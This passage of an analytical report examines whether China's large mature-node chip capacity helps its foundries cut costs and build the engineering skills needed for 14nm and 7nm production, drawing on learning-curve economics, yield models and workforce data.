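Production experience lowers cost mostly by raising yield, the share of chips that work. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, note that as many as 90% of chips can be defective early in a product's life, and that experience can bring the figure below 10%. A fab pays about the same to process a wafer whether or not its chips work, so the cost per working chip is the wafer's cost divided by the number of working chips. If yield rises from 10% to 90%, the cost per working chip falls by eight-ninths.

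The usual formula for the learning curve is

C(E) = C(1) × E^(−b)

where E is experience, normally measured as everything the company has made so far, C(E) is the cost of a unit at that point, C(1) is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how steeply cost falls. When experience doubles, cost changes by the factor

C(2E) / C(E) = 2^(−b)

E cancels out, so every doubling lowers cost by the same percentage. This percentage, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32. At that rate, a chip that costs $10 after the first million costs $8 after two million and $6.40 after four million. Each doubling takes twice as many chips as the last and lowers the cost per chip by less.

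For years the standard estimate of the learning rate for semiconductors was 28%. Irwin and Klenow traced it to a 1979 US Commerce Department study, which compared average chip prices with total output between 1964 and 1975 without controlling for anything else. Later estimates are mostly lower and use better data, but nearly all still infer costs from prices.

### Counting experience from another process

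The basic formula covers a single process. To include mature production, experience on the advanced node can be written as

E = Q(advanced) + θ × Q(mature)

where each Q is the number of wafers made so far and θ (theta) is the carry-over, the fraction of experience on one process that counts as experience on another. If θ is 1, a mature wafer teaches as much about the advanced process as an advanced wafer does. If θ is 0, it teaches nothing.

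Suppose a foundry has made 5 million mature wafers and 0.5 million advanced ones, and its learning rate is 20%. If θ is 0.1, the mature wafers count as another 0.5 million advanced ones, so experience doubles and advanced chips cost 20% less than they would have without the mature business. If θ is 0.01, the mature wafers count as only 50,000 advanced ones, so experience rises by a tenth and the saving is about 3%. Two analysts could therefore agree on the learning rate and every capacity figure but disagree about whether experience from mature production matters, because they assume different values of θ.

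The saving also depends on how many wafers the foundry has already made on the advanced node. The figures below are still based on 5 million mature wafers and a 20% learning rate.

| Carry-over (θ) | Saving after 50,000 advanced wafers | After 0.5 million | After 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 20% | 3% |
| 0.18 | 61% | 28% | 5% |

Experience at mature nodes therefore helps most at the start and matters less as the company gains direct experience at the advanced node. Even a small carry-over could be useful to a foundry just beginning at 7nm.

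Expansion also has diminishing returns. If the foundry in the example makes another 5 million mature wafers at a θ of 0.1, its advanced-node cost falls by a further 12%, compared with 20% for the first 5 million. SMIC could process 5 million 12-inch wafers in about ten months at its present capacity, and it has been making mature chips for over two decades, so it may already have learned most of what it can from mature production.

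### Evidence from memory chips

Irwin and Klenow were the first to test systematically how far learning extends beyond one firm and one product. They used quarterly shipments from 32 companies between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM, from 4K to 16M bits per chip. They found an average learning rate of about 20%.

They had no cost data, so they worked backwards from prices. In their model, a company's cost is

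cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

where 1.8 is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The adjustment matters because prices can fall without any learning. Suppose the first company to make a new chip has 40% of the market, and its share later drops to 5% as rivals arrive. With no change in its cost, the formula implies a price cut of 20%, which a simple comparison of price and output would mistake for learning. Irwin and Klenow also tried values of 1.4 and 2.2 in place of 1.8, and the average learning rate barely moved.

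A harder problem is that cumulative output and time always rise together. Better machines and purer materials arrive every year, and they would lower costs even at a company that learned nothing from its own production. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend to separate the two, the average learning rate fell only to 18%. That average is more trustworthy than the figure for any one product, because the individual results were erratic. The rates for five of the eight products (they counted a 5-volt version of the 16K chip separately) stayed close to 20%, but the rate for the 1M chip fell from 18% to 1% and the rate for the 4M chip rose from 19% to 32%.

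Their test of learning between generations bears most directly on China. They counted a fraction of the previous generation's output as experience with the current one, and estimated that fraction, which is the same idea as θ. Earlier output made a material difference in only two of seven cases, with a fraction of 0.36 from 4K to 16K chips and 0.13 from 256K to 1M. From 16K to 64K the estimate was 0.31, but so uncertain that the true value could have been zero. In the other four cases the fraction was practically nil.

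The history of the market fits these results. Seven companies that had not made earlier DRAMs for the open market entered at the 64K generation, while five established producers left, so lack of experience evidently did not keep newcomers out. At the time, many in Washington feared that Japan's lead in one generation of memory would give it a permanent lead in the next, much as some now fear that China's position in mature chips will carry over to advanced ones. Irwin and Klenow concluded that any such advantage was likely to be short-lived.

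Memory production is only partly comparable to logic production. A memory maker produces one repetitive design in enormous numbers, and a new generation replaces the old one within a few years. A foundry makes hundreds of designs on each process and may run 28nm and 14nm lines side by side for a decade or more, so its engineers have more time to apply lessons from one to the other. But moving from 28nm to 14nm requires a company to change the shape of its transistors, which could make more of its old experience irrelevant.

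### Evidence from foundries

The closest thing to a measurement of θ for foundries comes from Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*. They used 17,089 survey responses from foundries' customers. The survey covers 2004 to 2019 and records the price, quantity and technical features of each order. The model counts experience as

E = own output on the node + α × own output on all other nodes + µ × other countries' output on the node

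so α plays the role of θ. In the main version, α is 0.18, µ is 0.14 and the learning rate is 22%. The statistical uncertainty is considerable, with a 95% range for α of roughly 0.06 to 0.30. In the example above, with its 20% learning rate, that range gives a saving of anywhere from 13% to 36%.

The estimate has also changed a great deal during the project. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues' first draft (2024), which has the same title, put the learning rate at only 8% and described the results as preliminary. Slides for an October 2025 talk, *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, gave two very different values for α, depending on whether the model allowed countries to learn from each other. The last column below shows the result of applying each pair of estimates to the example of 5 million mature and 0.5 million advanced wafers, leaving out anything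 learned from abroad.

| Version | Learning from other countries | Learning rate | Carry-over (α) | Saving in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg and colleagues, 2024 | Included | 8% | 0.07 | 6% |
| Goldberg and colleagues, October 2025 | Excluded | 12% | 0.01 | 2% |
| Goldberg and colleagues, October 2025 | Included | 44% | 0.23 | 63% |
| Goldberg and colleagues, 2026 | Excluded | 12% | 0.17 | 18% |
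| Goldberg and colleagues, 2026 | Included | 22% | 0.18 | 31% |

Even the 6% for 2024 may be too high. In that draft, b is 0.054, which by the standard formula means a learning rate of under 4% and a saving of about 3%.

The estimated saving ranges from 2% to 63% within one research project, which makes it a poor basis for policy. The range is wide partly because the learning rate and the carry-over are hard to estimate separately. If a model counts more of a company's past output as experience, each new wafer adds proportionally less to the total. Experience then doubles fewer times while prices fall by the same amount, so the estimated effect of each doubling has to be larger. In the memory study, for example, the learning rate for the 16K chip rose from 29% to 44% once 4K output counted as experience. Combining a high carry-over from one model with a high learning rate from another will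 therefore exaggerate the estimated saving.

Estimating costs from prices is another weak point. To remove profit margins from the prices, the researchers estimate how readily customers switch between suppliers. In their 2024 estimate, a 1% price rise cut a supplier's sales by 2.6%. The figure was 6.4% in the October 2025 slides and 16.5% in the 2026 paper. The implied margins shrink from very large to thin across these estimates, so the same price data yield quite different costs. However, the 2026 estimates change little under different assumptions about competition, with α between 0.18 and 0.21 in all three variants.

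Wafer prices may also not reflect all of the learning, because foundry customers often bear part of the risk of defects. Goldberg and colleagues cite a contract in which TSMC guaranteed a yield of only 65% on the first 300 wafers. If the foundry later raises its yield from 70% to 90%, the customer gets more working chips from each wafer, but the wafer price need not fall. In the survey's yield data for 2005 to 2008, every order from China fell into the top band, above 75%, compared with 89% of orders from Taiwan. This is probably because China was making older chips, on which yields were already high, so good yields on mature lines should not be treated as a sign of readiness for advanced ones.

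The biggest shortcoming of α for assessing China's mature fabs is that it averages learning from older nodes to newer ones with learning in the other direction, and gives a 180nm wafer the same weight as a 28nm one. TSMC's engineers may well have used lessons from 28nm to improve a 65nm line, and the model would count that as carry-over too. The survey also identifies only the country where each wafer was made, so "own output" for China means the combined output of SMIC, Hua Hong and every other foundry there.

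Older evidence suggests that the distance between nodes matters. Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning-by-Doing*, found that chipmakers with experience of the immediately preceding generation were more likely to adopt a new process, but experience with still older generations made no detectable difference. They studied adoption, not production cost. Comments by TSMC's managers, which Goldberg and colleagues collected from its earnings calls, show a similar pattern for small steps between neighbouring FinFET processes. The managers expected 7nm production to "benefit greatly" from 10nm, and an improved 7nm process to build on the original one.

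If only experience from the nearest node carries over, most of China's mature capacity doesn't count. Suppose 1 million of the 5 million mature wafers in the example come from 28nm lines and the rest from older ones. With a θ of 0.1 for the 28nm wafers and zero for the others, the saving falls from 20% to 6%. Nexchip's display drivers and Silan's analogue chips would contribute almost nothing to the saving.

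These studies seem to suggest a carry-over of between zero and 0.2 from 28nm to 14nm, and much lower values for processes at 55nm and above. A value in the upper part of that range would really help a company starting out at 14nm. But neither the memory study nor the foundry study isolates the step from 28nm to 14nm.

### Learning as engineering work

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998), a study of fabs, found that the learning curve results from deliberate efforts to raise yield and cut cost, not just from production volume. Engineers find out why chips fail, change something and see whether it helps. The formula leaves out this work and treats learning as an automatic result of volume.

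Much of this work consists of experiments, and some fabs are far better at running them than others. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) used yield data from five plants to simulate the same controlled experiment in each. In all but the best plants, yields varied so much from wafer to wafer for unrelated reasons that engineers would often have drawn the wrong conclusion. A large, badly controlled fab may therefore learn less than a smaller one that keeps its process steady, which makes cumulative output an imperfect measure of what a company knows.

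Experience could therefore carry over in two ways. Some of what engineers learn at 28nm is a specific fix, such as the right setting for one machine, which helps at 14nm only if the same problem comes up there. They may also become better at running experiments and tracing defects, which would help on any process. The formula for E does not capture this second kind of learning, which would raise b by making the foundry learn faster on the advanced node, rather than give it a head start. If mature production raised a foundry's learning rate at 7nm from 20% to 22%, its cost would be 12% lower after five doublings, and the gap would keep widening. None of the studies measures this effect, though it may be the best argument for the value of mature production.

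Knowledge does not move easily even within a company. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing*, explain that many chipmaking steps depend on know-how that nobody fully understands scientifically. A recipe that works on one set of machines may fail on another. Hatch and Mowery found that some knowledge is lost whenever a company moves a new process from the development site to the factory. Companies did better when they had a dedicated development facility, when it was close to the factory, and when both used the same equipment.

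Some evidence suggests that good management can overcome distance. Engineers at IBM reported in 1982 that plants in Germany and Vermont regularly compared their yields on the same 64K memory chip, and that both had improved as a result. But those plants were making an identical product. SMIC makes its most advanced chips at a subsidiary in Shanghai, SMIC South, while much of its new mature capacity is in Beijing, Shenzhen and Tianjin. To benefit from work in those cities, SMIC South would need engineers to transfer knowledge between both sites and processes.

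Mature and advanced lines can also compete for engineers. Hatch and Mowery found that when a fab introduces a new process, it takes scarce engineers away from existing ones to "debug" it, and learning on the existing processes suffers. Expanding older processes could plausibly harm newer ones too, since engineers starting up a 28nm fab in Tianjin cannot spend the same months on yield problems at 7nm. China's shortage of experienced staff, which Zhang Rujing complains about, would make the conflict worse. The formula omits this effect, so a company with a small positive θ could still lose more than it gains.

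### Learning from other companies

Besides learning from its own production, a company can learn from other companies' production, which economists call a spillover. Spillovers matter here because estimates of China's mature capacity add up the output of many firms, and only a few of them make or plan to make advanced chips.

In the memory study, a chip made by another company contributed about 30% as much to a firm's experience as one of its own. Japanese and American firms learned about as much from each other as from companies in their own country, and Japanese firms did not learn faster than others. These findings weaken the idea of a national stock of experience that every Chinese foundry can use.

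How much mature production at one firm helps advanced production at another depends on what fraction of the learning reaches the second firm and what fraction of that applies to the new process. Irwin and Klenow's model multiplies the two fractions. From 256K to 1M chips, a unit of another company's older product counted as 0.33 × 0.13, or about 0.04, of a unit of direct experience. On that basis, a million mature wafers at Nexchip would help SMIC's advanced lines as much as about 40,000 extra advanced wafers made by SMIC itself. The benefit would be closer to zero if Nexchip's wafers were several generations behind.

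Learning from more advanced foreign companies is potentially much more valuable, because they have already made the same kind of chip. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that a wafer made on the same node in another country contributes about a seventh as much learning as one made at home. But a latecomer has made so few wafers that the rest of the world has often made far more than seven times as many, so foreign experience probably contributes more in total than the latecomer's own.

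The main evidence is that late entrants charge low prices from the beginning. When Chinese foundries started selling 90nm wafers, their prices were well below those of Taiwan and Japan and fell only slowly afterwards. Latecomers from other countries followed the same pattern. The researchers infer that these foundries started partway down the learning curve because others had already solved many of the problems. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out another explanation, which is that foundries received subsidies during their first years on a new node. Their model adjusts for wages and for subsidies that stay constant over time, but not for support that ends once a process becomes competitive.

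The survey cannot show how knowledge moves between countries, but several channels are likely. A toolmaker such as ASML improves its machines while working with TSMC, and later sells the improved machines to SMIC. A chip designer that uses two foundries tells the second what worked at the first. Foundries also license technology, form joint ventures and hire each other's engineers.

Export controls restrict most of these channels for advanced production. The customer channel has probably narrowed too, because SMIC now sells mostly to Chinese companies, and fewer of them can take advanced designs to TSMC. In slides from March 2025, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues cautioned that countries might not learn from each other this way if the industry becomes less global and more fragmented. Their historical review found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial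 foreign technology.

No study has measured learning at a company that is cut off in this way. The memory data end in 1992 and the foundry data in 2019, a year before the United States put SMIC on the Entity List. The formula can at least indicate the direction of the effect. The foundry in the earlier example has made 5 million mature and 0.5 million advanced wafers. If foreign companies have made 20 million wafers on the same advanced node and the foundry can learn from them, the 2026 estimates imply that its mature experience lowers its advanced cost by only 8%, because it already has so much other experience to draw on. If it is completely cut off, its mature experience lowers that cost by 31%, but its advanced chips cost almost 50% more than they would with access to foreign knowledge.

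The controls may therefore make mature experience more valuable to China while leaving its advanced producers worse off overall. The controls also raise the starting cost, C(1), because a foundry without EUV machines needs extra patterning steps. If those steps made each advanced chip 50% more expensive, the foundry would need about three and a half times as much experience to return to the original cost, assuming a 20% learning rate. For the 5 million mature wafers to supply all of it, θ would have to be about 0.25, which is higher than the latest estimate for foundries.

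## Which manufacturing skills carry over from 28nm to 14nm and 7nm

Economists' estimates of carry-over are averages over hundreds of manufacturing steps, some of which barely change between nodes. A fab keeps dust off its wafers in much the same way at 28nm and 7nm, but a 28nm fab does not make the fins used in 14nm and 7nm transistors. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Bumpy Road To FinFETs*, written around 2014 as the leading companies were making this transition, estimated that processes below 20nm have 30–40% more steps than 28nm processes. If every 28nm step survived in some form, a 28nm engineer would recognize about three-quarters of the steps in an early FinFET process.

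That fraction overstates the value of the experience, because a defect from any step can ruin a chip. Even if the familiar steps ruin no chips, yield is only 30% when the new ones ruin 70%.

| Part of the process | At 28nm | At 14nm and 7nm | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness, process control, maintenance, scheduling | Standard practice in any 12-inch fab | Same methods, tighter limits | High |
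| Immersion lithography | One exposure for nearly every layer | Several patterning steps for the densest layers | Partial |
| Gate | Usually high-k metal on a flat channel | Similar materials around a fin | Fairly high |
| Strained epitaxy | Crystal grown in pits beside the gate | Crystal grown on fins | Partial |
| Fins | None | Etching, filling and doping of tall, narrow fins | Almost none |
| Contacts | Resistance a minor problem | Resistance a major problem, new materials | Low |

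### Running a clean and stable factory

A single particle can break a wire or join two that should be separate. Fabs therefore filter their air, purify their water and chemicals, and move 12-inch wafers between machines in sealed pods. A company that controls contamination well at 28nm has an advantage over one that has never run a 12-inch fab. But smaller particles can ruin chips with smaller features, so a company making 7nm chips also has to find and remove particles that are too small to matter at 28nm.

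Fabs use statistical process control to keep each step steady. Engineers measure a sample of wafers after the step, plot the results, and investigate when a measurement is more than about three standard deviations from the average. The same charts work at any node, but the tolerances shrink at smaller ones. Suppose the width of a fab's printed lines has a standard deviation of 1nm. If the design tolerates an error of 4nm either way, about 6 lines in 100,000 fall outside the limit. If a denser design tolerates only 2nm, nearly 5 in 100 do, which makes the same process unusable.

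Maintenance and scheduling change less. Technicians at any node clean the machines' chambers, replace worn parts and run test wafers before production resumes. Schedulers route thousands of wafers that return to the same machines dozens of times, and some steps must start within hours of the previous one, before the exposed surface degrades. A 7nm wafer returns more often, but the scheduling problem is the same. Bohn's simulations suggest that a steady production line may also help a company learn faster at a new node.

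### Printing and aligning the layers

Staff at a 28nm fab already know how to run immersion scanners. They can keep bubbles in the water from spoiling the image, hold focus across a wafer and correct for lens heating. They also have experience with overlay, the alignment between layers.

Multi-patterning makes alignment matter within a layer as well. In its simplest form, litho-etch-litho-etch, the fab prints and etches half of the pattern, then the other half, according to SemiWiki. An alignment error in a single exposure moves all the lines together and leaves the gaps between them unchanged, but with two exposures the same error moves every second line towards one neighbour and away from the other. If lines repeat every 40nm with gaps of 20nm, a 3nm error produces alternating gaps of 17nm and 23nm. A current ASML immersion scanner has an overlay of 1.3nm, according to Tom's Hardware's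 *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, but heating and etching distort the wafer between exposures and add to the error.

The number of exposures also grows. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* cites ASML's count of 34 lithography steps at 7nm with immersion scanners alone, compared with nine with EUV. If each step ruined 1% of the chips, 34 steps would ruin 29% of them and nine would ruin 9%.

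For some of the densest layers, fabs avoid much of the alignment problem with self-aligned patterning. The fab prints a row of temporary ridges, coats them with a thin film, etches the film off the flat surfaces and then removes the ridges. This leaves a thin wall of film on each side of where a ridge stood, so each printed line becomes two. Repeating the process gives four lines, which is self-aligned quadruple patterning. The spacing depends mostly on the thickness of the film and the precision of the etching, and small errors in either leave the lines unevenly spaced. Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* calls this fault pitch walking. Rick Gottscho of the toolmaker Lam Research told Semiconductor Engineering that quadruple patterning creates three dimensions that must all be identical.

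Engineers on a 28nm logic line get almost no practice at self-aligned patterning. Memory makers have used it for years, so CXMT's etching and deposition engineers may have more relevant experience than those at a much larger 28nm foundry.

*FinFET Design, Manufacturability, and Reliability*, by the chip-design software company Synopsys, describes the wiring stage as essentially the same for planar and FinFET chips. This is fair for early FinFETs, since TSMC and Samsung largely reused the wiring from their 20nm processes, but it is misleading at 7nm. SMIC's N+3, the latest in a series of processes that began at 14nm, has wires that repeat every 32.5nm and needs quadruple patterning on the tightest layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to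 date* points out that transistors get gradually worse as their dimensions drift, but wiring yield can collapse suddenly once alignment errors exceed what the design allows. Engineers who have worked only with single exposures will not have seen such a collapse.

### Building the transistor

The gate is probably the part of an advanced transistor that 28nm engineers know best. In older chips, a thin layer of silicon oxide insulates the gate from the channel. By 28nm that layer would have to be so thin that current would leak through it, so most 28nm processes use a thicker layer of a hafnium compound and a metal gate instead of a silicon one. This design is called a high-k metal gate because the compound has a high dielectric constant, or k. The metal can't withstand the hottest steps, so the fab usually builds a dummy gate first, finishes those steps, removes the dummy and fills the space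 with very thin layers of metal.

FinFET processes keep this sequence. *Miniaturization of CMOS* (Radamson, He and colleagues, 2019), a review from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes the flow after the fins are formed as "similar to the planar transistors", with the same dummy gate, the same insulating spacers beside it and the same replacement of the dummy gate with a high-k metal gate. But the films have to cover three sides of a fin evenly, and removing leftover material from around tall fins takes extra etching, which can damage the fins.

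Not every mature line provides this experience. Some cheaper 28nm processes and nearly all foundry processes at 40nm and above kept the older oxide and silicon gate. Engineers at a 55nm fab therefore learn little about the gate of a 14nm chip, which fits Cabral and Leiblein's evidence that the distance between nodes matters.

Fins are new to a planar chipmaker. The test wafers in *Epitaxial diamond-hexagonal silicon nano-ribbon growth on (001) silicon* have 14nm-generation fins that stand 100–130nm tall and repeat every 45nm, a spacing well below what an immersion scanner can print in one exposure. The gap between fins narrows from 25nm at the top to 10nm at the bottom, and the fab has to fill it with oxide without leaving holes. Radamson and colleagues describe several other difficulties. Fin depth usually depends on how long the etching lasts, and fins near the edge of the wafer vary more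 than those in the middle. Chipmakers add electrically active atoms, called dopants, by firing them at the silicon, but closely spaced fins shield one another from the beam. The impact also damages the crystal, and the heat treatment that repairs it can leave new defects.

Skill in strained epitaxy carries over only in part. Epitaxy means growing one crystal on another. Since the 90nm generation, chipmakers have grown silicon-germanium at both ends of the channel in p-type transistors, where it squeezes the silicon and increases the current. They raised the share of germanium from 19% at 90nm to 45% at 22nm. A planar process grows the crystal in a pit beside the gate, while a FinFET process grows it on the fin, so any damage to the fin also spoils the new crystal. Growth also depends on how much bare silicon is nearby, because areas with more of it use up the gas faster. Engineers know this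 effect from planar chips, but they have to correct for it again with each new structure.

The contacts that connect a transistor to its wiring shrink to about 16nm at the 7nm node. Their resistance, which had little effect in older chips, can match or exceed that of the channel. Intel's FinFETs use titanium silicide instead of nickel at the contacts, according to slides by Siliconics. For N+3, SMIC seems to have reduced the number of fins per transistor and placed contacts directly over working gates. Both changes increase transistor density, but Tom's Hardware notes that they add cost and could lower yield.

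Faults are also harder to find in FinFETs. In about 2014, no single instrument could make all the 12 or more measurements that a FinFET requires. Memory tests written for planar chips miss some of the ways FinFETs fail, according to Synopsys' *Is FinFET Process the Right Choice for Your Next SoC?*. An engineer who can diagnose a bad 28nm wafer from its test results would therefore have to relearn part of that skill. Even Intel, which had been making FinFETs at 22nm since 2011, delayed its 14nm process because of poor yield.

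Fully depleted silicon-on-insulator (FD-SOI) transistors would preserve more of a planar chipmaker's experience than FinFETs would. They are flat, with a layer of insulation beneath a very thin channel. *CMOS Scaling for the 5 nm Node and Beyond* (Radamson, Miao et al., 2024) reports that they need only small changes in production, although the special wafers cost more and are difficult to make uniform. SMIC chose FinFETs, and GlobalFoundries dropped its plan to make FD-SOI chips at the Chengdu plant that Hua Hong later took over.

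### Why yield on small chips is a poor guide

Companies often point to high yields as evidence of skill, but the figure depends heavily on the size of the chip. In the simplest model, defects fall on a wafer at random, and a single one ruins a chip. A chip of area A then has A × D defects on average, where D is the defect density, and the chance that it has none is

Y = e^(−A×D)

At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of 0.2 cm² microcontrollers work. At the same defect density, 6 cm² AI processors average three defects each, and about 5% work. Each processor covers the area of 30 microcontrollers, so it works only if all 30 would have worked in its place.

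| Defects per cm² | Mature chip (0.2 cm²) | Phone processor (1 cm²) | AI processor (6 cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 82% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 61% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 78% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 90% | 55% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 95% | 74% |

A mature fab can thus report a yield above 90% with a defect density far too high for making AI processors. It may also have little reason to improve, because cutting defects from 0.5 to 0.1 per square centimetre would give it only 8% more working microcontrollers, while a maker of AI processors would get 11 times as many working chips. Carmakers provide a stronger incentive because they demand extremely low failure rates. To meet them, a fab has to remove even defects that an ordinary test would miss.

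The defect density of a company's 28nm line also does not carry over to its 7nm line. If every step adds the same number of defects, a process with 35% more steps has 35% more defects. That alone would raise D from 0.5 to about 0.68 and cut the yield of the AI processor from 5% to below 2%. The smaller features would reduce the yield further.

In other ways the formula is too harsh on large chips. Real defects tend to cluster, so some chips get several and more of the others escape. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* calls the simple formula "badly pessimistic" for large chips. A widely used alternative, which *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) also adopts, is

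Y = (1 + A×D/c)^(−c)

where a smaller c means more clustering. With c at 3 and D at 0.5, the microcontroller still yields about 90%, but the yield of the AI processor rises from 5% to about 13%.

Designers can also make chips that tolerate defects. An AI processor contains many identical calculating units, and the maker can switch off the faulty ones and sell the chip with the rest. Sadi and Guin (2020), in *Test and Yield Loss Reduction of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators*, found that such chips could have faults in 5% of these units and lose less than 1% of their accuracy. If a 6 cm² processor could work around any defect in 70% of its area, its yield under the simple formula would be 41% instead of 5%. The WSE-3, made by the American company Cerebras, is a single chip of 462 cm². At 0.1 defects per square centimetre it would have about 46 defects, and the chance of a perfect one is practically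 zero. But with enough small cores and spare connections, those defects would disable at most 2.2 square millimetres of it, according to *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025). Because this tolerance comes from the chip's design, a company such as Huawei could get many more usable AI processors from SMIC without any improvement in SMIC's factory.

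The formula can also overestimate yield, because it counts only random defects. A misaligned layer or badly etched fins can ruin every chip in part of a wafer, regardless of chip size. These are the faults most likely to affect a foundry new to multi-patterning, and a record of low random defects at 28nm is a poor predictor of them.

### How much of the new capacity is for specialty chips

Much of China's mature capacity makes specialty chips on adapted older processes, rather than the standard logic chips that 14nm and 7nm processes are for. Power processes known as BCD combine precise analogue circuits, digital logic and high-current transistors on one chip. Embedded flash puts permanent memory inside a microcontroller, and high-voltage processes make display drivers. SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) calls this work "horizontal development", in contrast to making transistors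 smaller.

The announcement lists seven research projects, all at 28nm or above. Only one, a low-leakage 28nm process, is close to standard logic. The others are for embedded memory at 28nm and 180nm, radio chips at 65nm, power chips at 90nm, power and analogue chips on 8-inch wafers, and display drivers. The list can't be complete, because SMIC now produces N+3 chips and none of these projects is below 28nm. It is good evidence of what SMIC's mature business is working on, but not of how SMIC divides its research between mature and advanced processes.

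Engineers on these projects learn to isolate high voltages, grow thick oxides and keep a memory cell reliable for many years in a hot car, but little of this helps them make the fins in 14nm and 7nm transistors. A 28nm embedded-flash process is a partial exception, because its engineers may have to fit the memory around a high-k metal gate and keep both working.

Published capacity figures seldom separate specialty chips from logic, so any estimate of the split is rough. TechInsights' *Top-Tier 300mm Fabs Ramp Up Wafer Capacity in 2025* (2025) describes SMIC and Hua Hong as dominant in logic and embedded processes, while Nexchip, Silan and others expand in power, analogue and specialty chips. Hua Hong's second Wuxi fab, for 83,000 wafers a month, is for automotive chips. The state-owned foundry Chongqing Xinlian is also building an automotive-chip fab, initially for 20,000. Nexchip's planned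 fab would add 55,000, probably in large part for display drivers, image sensors and similar products. SMIC's Beijing project, for 100,000, makes a mixture. The two automotive fabs account for 40% of these 258,000 wafers a month, and counting Nexchip's fab as specialty raises the share to about 60%. The total leaves out SMIC's three other large projects, so the true share could be lower or higher. Specialty chips have also contributed to SMIC's growth. Ma reports that power chips, specialty memory and controllers pushed its third-quarter revenue in 2026 above its forecast.

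### Technicians and integration engineers

Some fab workers' skills carry over to a new process better than others'. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides fab staff into engineers and scientists, technicians who maintain the tools and the building, and production-line workers. Technicians and production-line workers have most of the skills that 28nm shares with 14nm and 7nm. Someone who can maintain an etching machine on a 28nm line can learn to maintain a similar one on a 7nm line fairly quickly.

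The new skills are mostly needed by engineers, especially process-integration engineers, who combine the separate steps into a working process. They have to understand how the steps affect each other, because a change to the fin etch may require a different oxide fill, which may in turn affect the gate. TSMC (2026) says in a recruitment notice that its integration engineers first define the transistor architecture of a new node, then develop a manufacturable process and design test structures to evaluate it. An engineer who keeps an established 28nm process running may never have done this work.

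Technicians and advanced process researchers need different training. Huxiu's *6.7万半导体人才缺口背后* (2026) draws lessons for China from a forecast that the United States could be short of 67,000 chip workers by 2030, about 39% of them technicians and 41% engineers. Nearly two-thirds of the missing engineers would need a master's degree or a doctorate. The article argues that local colleges can train technicians, but that a course of a few months can't prepare someone to lead advanced process research.

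SMIC had 2,420 research staff in June 2026, or 11.9% of its workforce. About three-quarters had a master's degree or a doctorate. 84% were under 40, and only 34 were 50 or older. SMIC doesn't disclose how many of the 2,420 work on integration or on advanced nodes, but given their ages, few can have worked on several process generations from start to finish. SMIC lists the loss of technical staff as a business risk and describes the competition for them as fierce.

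### Do mature fabs supply these engineers or compete for them?

China no longer simply lacks people who want to work in chips. In 2023, Taipei Times reported an estimated shortfall of 200,000 workers, rapid growth in university courses and a doubling of entry-level salaries. By October 2026, many of the new graduates were struggling to find jobs. Yicai Global's *China's Chip Talent Market Splits as Experience Trumps Degrees* reports that chip job postings rose 22.2% in the first nine months of the year, but 62% of them asked for three to ten years' experience. An executive told Yicai that engineers typically need three to five years of project work to become fully capable.

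The best argument that mature fabs supply talent is that they can give graduates the years of experience they need, while an advanced line can't easily take on large numbers of beginners. A graduate who joined a new 28nm fab in 2023 would now be reaching a useful level of experience. Mature fabs may also have better teachers. The Hoover Institution's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* describes how China built its chip industry partly by hiring experienced people from abroad. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, but they can still work at a fab that makes only mature chips.

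There is also evidence of competition for staff. In 2023, a survey reported by DIGITIMES found that the staff shortage was especially severe in manufacturing, just as SMIC and Hua Hong were expanding their mature lines. At an industry forum in March 2026, Lee Haiming of Chongqing Xinlian said that keeping skilled staff was one of the main limits on how fast foundries can expand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years*. Two months later, an employee of a leading Chinese foundry told Ruan, in *AI虹吸成熟产能 国产晶圆代工开启提价扩产周期*, that its engineers could not keep up with the work and were on duty much more often. The foundry cannot be SMIC, because its utilisation had nearly doubled since the previous autumn, when SMIC's lines were already almost full.

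Chip design companies may draw more engineers away from advanced manufacturing than mature-node production does. SMIC lost 17% of its employees in 2020, nearly 70% of them from Shanghai and Beijing, where it has its most advanced plants, according to Sixth Tone. An industry professional told the outlet that manufacturing engineers were leaving for design companies. Those figures are old, but engineers still have a financial incentive to leave. SMIC's research staff earned an average of $35,000 in the first half of 2026, or about $70,000 a year, while the average advertised salary for work on chiplets, small chips that designers combine in one package, was about $97,000, based on Yicai's figures. Demand for engineers is growing fastest in AI chip design, memory and packaging.

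None of these sources tracks individual engineers from mature lines to advanced ones, so the net effect can only be estimated. Mature fabs probably add to the supply of technicians and ordinary process engineers over about five years, and compete for experienced staff in the meantime. How much they compete for integration engineers depends on the kind of expansion a company chooses. Copying an established 28nm process to another site takes some of these engineers' time, but each new power, memory or display process needs a team to integrate its steps. These specialty processes may therefore take the most engineering time away from advanced development while giving engineers the least relevant experience.

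## Whether large mature volume has led foundries to advanced processes

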